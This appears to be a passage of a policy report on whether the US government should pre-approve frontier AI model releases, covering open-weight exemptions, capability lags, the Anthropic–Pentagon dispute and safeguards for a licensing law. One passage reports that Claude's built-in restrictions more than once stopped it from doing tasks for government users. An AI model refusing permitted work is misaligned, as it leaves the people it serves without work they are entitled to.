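Losing open-weight models would matter because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't change or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

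### The American exemption

The White House chose not to review open models, at least at first. Under its August 2026 framework, it asks to review only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models made by American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Officials reportedly told companies that Chinese open models were also exempt. Axios adds that the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

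The exemption may have been temporary. Xinhua, drawing on American reports, said officials might review an exempt model later if its abilities jumped. A week after the meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not tell whether officials had made the change.

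Supporters of the exemption want American companies to offer an alternative to cheap Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter against restricting open models too early, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting on the exemption for Chinese models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference that a rigid regime would be out of date within 48 hours of finishing any process. The Biden administration also declined to restrict open models, but its 2024 report found only that restrictions weren't needed "right now", in the words of Fortune (2024). Models have become far better at hacking since then.

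Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain from limits on open ones, just as Nvidia gains when more people run open models on its chips. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some open-model developers also dislike the exemption for open models, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

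At present, the best argument for the exemption for open weights is that American open models trail Chinese ones. On 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, matched the level closed models had reached 177 days earlier, while the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. Blocking Ergo would keep little from an attacker who can download the stronger Chinese model. This argument would fail as soon as an American company published the most capable open model. An exemption for models no more dangerous than those already available would make more sense than one for all open-weight models. Under a compulsory law, a blanket exemption would also let a company avoid review by publishing its model's weights, the one form of release it can't reverse.

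### What a delay can buy

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

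The gap is longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The true gaps may be longer, because laboratories have private models that outsiders can't score and because open models may do better on public tests than on new ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

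The table shows how much of each gap would remain if a review delayed the closed model's launch and the open developer kept to its schedule.

| Measure | Gap without a review | After a 30-day review | After a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days | 34 days | None; the open model would come out 26 days first |
| Best open model on 3 December | 93 days | 63 days | 3 days |
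| Best open model at hacking | About 180 to 210 days | 150 to 180 days | 90 to 120 days |

A 90-day review could therefore use up an American company's entire commercial lead, and a 30-day review could use up a third to a half of it. The loss would be smaller if the review overlapped with the company's own testing, or if the open developer learned from the closed model's answers and so also had to wait for that model to launch.

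Defenders benefit if they get a model before the public does. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, Zhipu had released an open model with similar skills and weak safeguards. The defenders could not have stopped that release, but they had time to find many of the vulnerabilities before it.

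Users remain exposed to a security flaw until they receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which its maker had published but not yet sent to users, to work out how to attack six recent versions at a cost of about $1,000 each. A review period is therefore much more useful if software makers deliver their fixes during it as well as write them. It would help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a new vaccine in 90 days.

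### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

A three-month lead is short enough for delays to matter. In June 2026, after the government had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the former Biden adviser Saif Khan said the result was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). American closed models were still ahead in December, but the restrictions lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a permanent system would do.

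The effect of prior approval on the race depends on whether the law delays only a model's launch or also its internal use. If a company can use its new model internally during a review, its engineers keep working on the next one. The review then delays each launch by the same amount, so the lag doesn't grow from one model to the next, although lost sales leave less money for research.

Requiring approval before internal use could set a company back more each time. If a company produced two generations of models a year and had to wait 60 days before using each one for research, it would spend 120 days a year working with the previous model instead of its newest one. If this made research a third slower during those days, the company would lose the equivalent of 40 days of research a year, and a 93-day lead would last a little over two years. Supporters of such a rule have to argue that the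 extra safety is worth that loss, or that China will slow down too.

America's advantage in chips makes it less likely that a 30-day review would decide the AI race with China. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have come close despite this, so the advantage doesn't guarantee that America will stay ahead.

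An American developer can register in another country within days, but it can't easily replace its data centres there. Moving also wouldn't free it from a law that applied to every model sold in the United States. A law that covered only training on American soil would be much easier to escape, especially for a small developer that rents its computers.

### Reaching models from abroad

The current American framework depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. A law that made approval compulsory could go further. Foreign companies would need approval to sell their services in the American market, and American businesses could not legally build products on unapproved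 open models, though criminals would still download those models.

Controls on computing would reach some of those people too. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each, over 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most users therefore have to rent computers, and a cloud company could refuse to run an unapproved model or report customers who used it for attacks. But attackers could rent from a company in another country, and small models soon catch up with large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Limits on exports of advanced chips work earlier, by making large models harder to train.

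Only an agreement that included China could stop the release of the most dangerous open weights. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that American AI executives discussed a possible global forum for AI standards with President Trump at the G7 summit in June. But China is not a member of the G7, and its own rules for public chatbots do not include tests for hacking or weapons skills. It does have a reason to negotiate, since anyone can use a Chinese open model to attack Chinese companies.

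An agreement not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability would be easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can see when weights are published and inspectors would not have to enter a data centre. The two governments would still have to agree on the test, and Chinese companies would have to give up part of a strategy that has won them customers around the world.

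## Can a government be trusted with the power to block a model?

A regulator that can block a dangerous model could also block a safe one to punish its maker for criticising the president. In 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors, and two federal courts disagreed about whether it had acted lawfully. The government did this without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would leave the risk of political retaliation in place, while a well-written law could put tighter limits on officials than they face now.

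Critics of prior approval mainly worry that officials might punish companies they dislike, control what models say, come under the influence of the companies they regulate, or lack the skill and staff to judge a model.

### Retaliation

Officials who control access to a market can punish a company without admitting why, especially if they cite national security. The best evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

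On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to his demands. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even on unrelated work.

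The government's only written justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both announcements. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He probably would not have sent that email if he had really feared sabotage. In August the court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure.

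Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that other government contractors feared the same treatment, so a threat like this can silence companies that officials never punish. The dispute concerned government purchasing, where any department may choose another supplier. A licensing authority could do more damage, because a company refused a licence would lose all its customers for that model.

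### Why two courts disagreed

The Defense Department also excluded Anthropic under a second law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. The table compares that decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with the California ruling.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
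| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What did the court review? | The designation and the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth | Exclusion from the department's own supply chain |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, because Anthropic had no notice beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could then object |

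The different laws and measures explain part of the disagreement, but the courts also read the government's motives differently. The D.C. Circuit majority had some grounds for its view, since Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. But the evidence in the California case was that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix one such refusal and had told the department before the ban that it did not object to the operation.

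Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted a rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

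Whatever the full court decides, the case shows why a licensing law needs careful drafting. If the law let officials block a model whenever "any person" might misuse or manipulate it, they could block almost any model. A law that named the dangers and required evidence that the model in question made them worse would be harder to use against a critic.

### Control of what models say

An authority that decides when a model can launch could also ask the company to change the model's answers to political questions. The company would have an expensive product awaiting approval and little reason to publicise the request. China's filing tests enforce political limits openly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that US officials could make such demands in secret, and cites Trump's executive order against "woke AI". It gives no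 example of a demand made during the review of a frontier model, so this worry rests on weaker evidence than the worry about retaliation.

Even a politically neutral safety test can affect speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that safety training can unintentionally increase some of a model's political biases. A law could reduce this danger by limiting tests to listed abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and by forbidding officials to set conditions about lawful opinions. It should also let a company publish any request it receives, because a ban on secret demands is useless if nobody hears of them.

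### Capture by the companies

Regulators depend on companies for information, and some hope to work for them later, so over time they may come to protect the largest companies from competition or scrutiny. The clearest warning from another industry is Boeing, where employees kept concerns about the 737 MAX from the aviation regulator. The White House showed its AI review framework only to selected companies, but this doesn't prove that those companies control the reviewers, who restricted models from two of the biggest laboratories.

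Favouritism towards one company may be a more immediate danger than capture by the whole industry. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Usual safeguards include publishing officials' financial interests and meetings, and making them wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. But these rules make it harder to hire experts, who can earn much more at an AI laboratory.

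### Lack of skill and staff

The memo against Anthropic contained a basic technical error. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic can't access or alter a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government later stopped defending the claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could easily have corrected this "core misunderstanding" if officials had asked it first.

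The specialist testing bodies know far more than the memo's author did, but they are small. The US testing centre gets $10 million a year, while Britain's AISI has roughly $80 million and more than a hundred technical experts. The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Charging developers fees would raise more money, as it does for drug reviews, but the fees should not depend on how many models the authority approves.

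Even a well-funded regulator would have to decide what to measure. In "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. They argued that all four raise the same practical problems of deciding which agency enforces the rules, keeping the rules' scope from growing, and turning aims such as trustworthiness into standards when experts disagree about how to measure them. They also warned that regulators can't pursue every aim at once, because some conflict with others.

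These problems affect some of the four proposals more than others. A registry mainly needs a clear definition of which models belong on it. Disclosure is easy to require, but checking a company's statements takes expertise. Auditors need a standard to audit against and independence from the company. Licensing needs all of these, and a mistake can keep a useful product off the market. An authority could therefore start with registration and incident reports, and refuse models only for the few dangers it can already test for reasonably well.

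### What two opposing critics would do

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian one, both say that the US review of frontier models is secret and that officials can use it to punish companies. The Cato Institute calls the review "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because a company cannot trace or dispute the decision. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

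It also quotes evidence that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company said so, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned open access. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

The two think tanks want different laws. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. It suggests Congress may need to let the president restrict models temporarily, as part of broader rules for frontier AI. Officials would have to disclose each restriction and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style reviews and wants a statute that covers only significant risks and clearly limits regulators.

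Cato's narrow scope is sensible, because a broad mandate gives officials more pretexts to block a model. But a narrow AI law that left other powers alone would not have protected Anthropic, since officials used export controls and procurement law. The Center for American Progress would apply its safeguards to any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. Congress could combine that rule with Cato's short list of risks.

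### Would the US Constitution allow prior approval?

Mark and Scher conclude that prior approval can survive a constitutional challenge if Congress designs it carefully. The first issue is whether releasing a model is protected speech. In a 1990s case about encryption, a federal appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers use to communicate, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code and are probably unprotected, while training algorithms probably are protected. They expect courts to treat a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions, and a court might see published weights differently, since researchers share them partly so others can study them.

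If releasing a model is protected speech, requiring a licence is a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it happens. Courts can still allow it if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides for court review and makes the government justify a refusal. A law that is neutral about content doesn't need these safeguards. Testing whether a model gives instructions for making weapons might not count as neutral, in which case the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

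Making the government justify a refusal fits awkwardly with prior approval, which requires the developer to demonstrate safety. A law could reconcile the two by making the developer supply the evidence and the authority defend its conclusion in court. Suppose again that nobody can tell how much Heron, the imaginary frontier model, would help a novice make a biological weapon. To block Heron, the authority would have to show why that uncertainty was itself a serious danger. This is easier than proving an attack is coming, but harder than declaring the application incomplete.

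The Constitution also requires a fair procedure. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. An AI developer would probably also be entitled to a hearing before losing a licence, except in an emergency. Courts have, for example, let officials seize diseased food before hearing objections. Mark and Scher also recommend licences that expire, so that a developer does not gain a permanent claim to one.

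Congress can let an agency write detailed rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that Anthropic's designation lacked one, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models without a new law.

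One proposal is that Congress exempt the new agency from ordinary rule-making because the process is too slow. The White House can take 90 days to review a draft rule, public comment often takes another 60, and a second review can take 90 more, for a total of 240 days. But public comment is also how small companies and critics find out about a bad rule before it applies. A better compromise would let the agency issue urgent rules immediately but make them expire after a year unless it had completed a public consultation.

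### Which safeguards would work?

**Published standards** would let a company show that it had met the same requirements as its rivals. They would also answer Cato's complaint that nobody knows what made Anthropic's Fable 5 too dangerous, or what later made it safe enough. The authority should publish its methods and pass marks but keep some test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

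Deadlines stop officials from blocking a model by never deciding, provided that they can't keep extending the deadline by asking for more evidence. But an understaffed agency can still refuse a model it hasn't had time to examine.

Written reasons helped in the California case because the judge could compare the Pentagon's memo with the facts. But officials had announced the punishment before they wrote the memo. A law should require the government to give written reasons, including the findings of its technical staff, before a decision takes effect. It should also let a judge read any classified parts in private.

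**An independent agency** would make it harder for a president to order a particular result. The three newest bills in Congress would instead put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the export-control letter against Anthropic. Congress could create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. Independence would not protect the agency from capture by the companies it regulates.

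An appeal to a court works only if judges are willing to examine the decision quickly. The California judge suspended the measures against Anthropic after 27 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other exclusion. It ruled about five months later, a delay equal to a third to a half of the commercial life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. At the hearing in May, two judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A licensing law should also set a deadline for the court and require judges to check the technical evidence even when officials invoke national security.

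**Several accredited evaluators** would prevent one hostile office from controlling every test, but they could make capture worse if developers chose among them. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can try three in turn and needs only one pass, the chance that the model gets through is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a model, and their errors are independent. If all three examine the model and two must agree, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 10 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if they all used the same flawed tests, so the authority should assign evaluators who use different methods.

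### If officials cannot refuse, who decides?

If the government cannot block a model, a few companies decide which models to release. They do not have to explain their decisions to the people they put at risk, who cannot appeal or vote the executives out. Hegseth had a fair point that "unelected tech executives" should not control the armed forces, though the way he punished Anthropic was indefensible. Voters chose neither Anthropic's limits on surveillance nor OpenAI's release standards.

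Leaving decisions to several competing companies is still safer in some ways than giving them to a government, including for control of speech. A company can withhold only its own model, and a customer who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another, whereas a government can impose the same political limits on every chatbot at once.

Competition does not offer the same protection against a catastrophe. If four developers hold back models that could help someone start an epidemic but a fifth releases one, the public still faces the danger. This is the best reason to give a government the power to refuse a release, and also a reason to limit that power to dangers on this scale.
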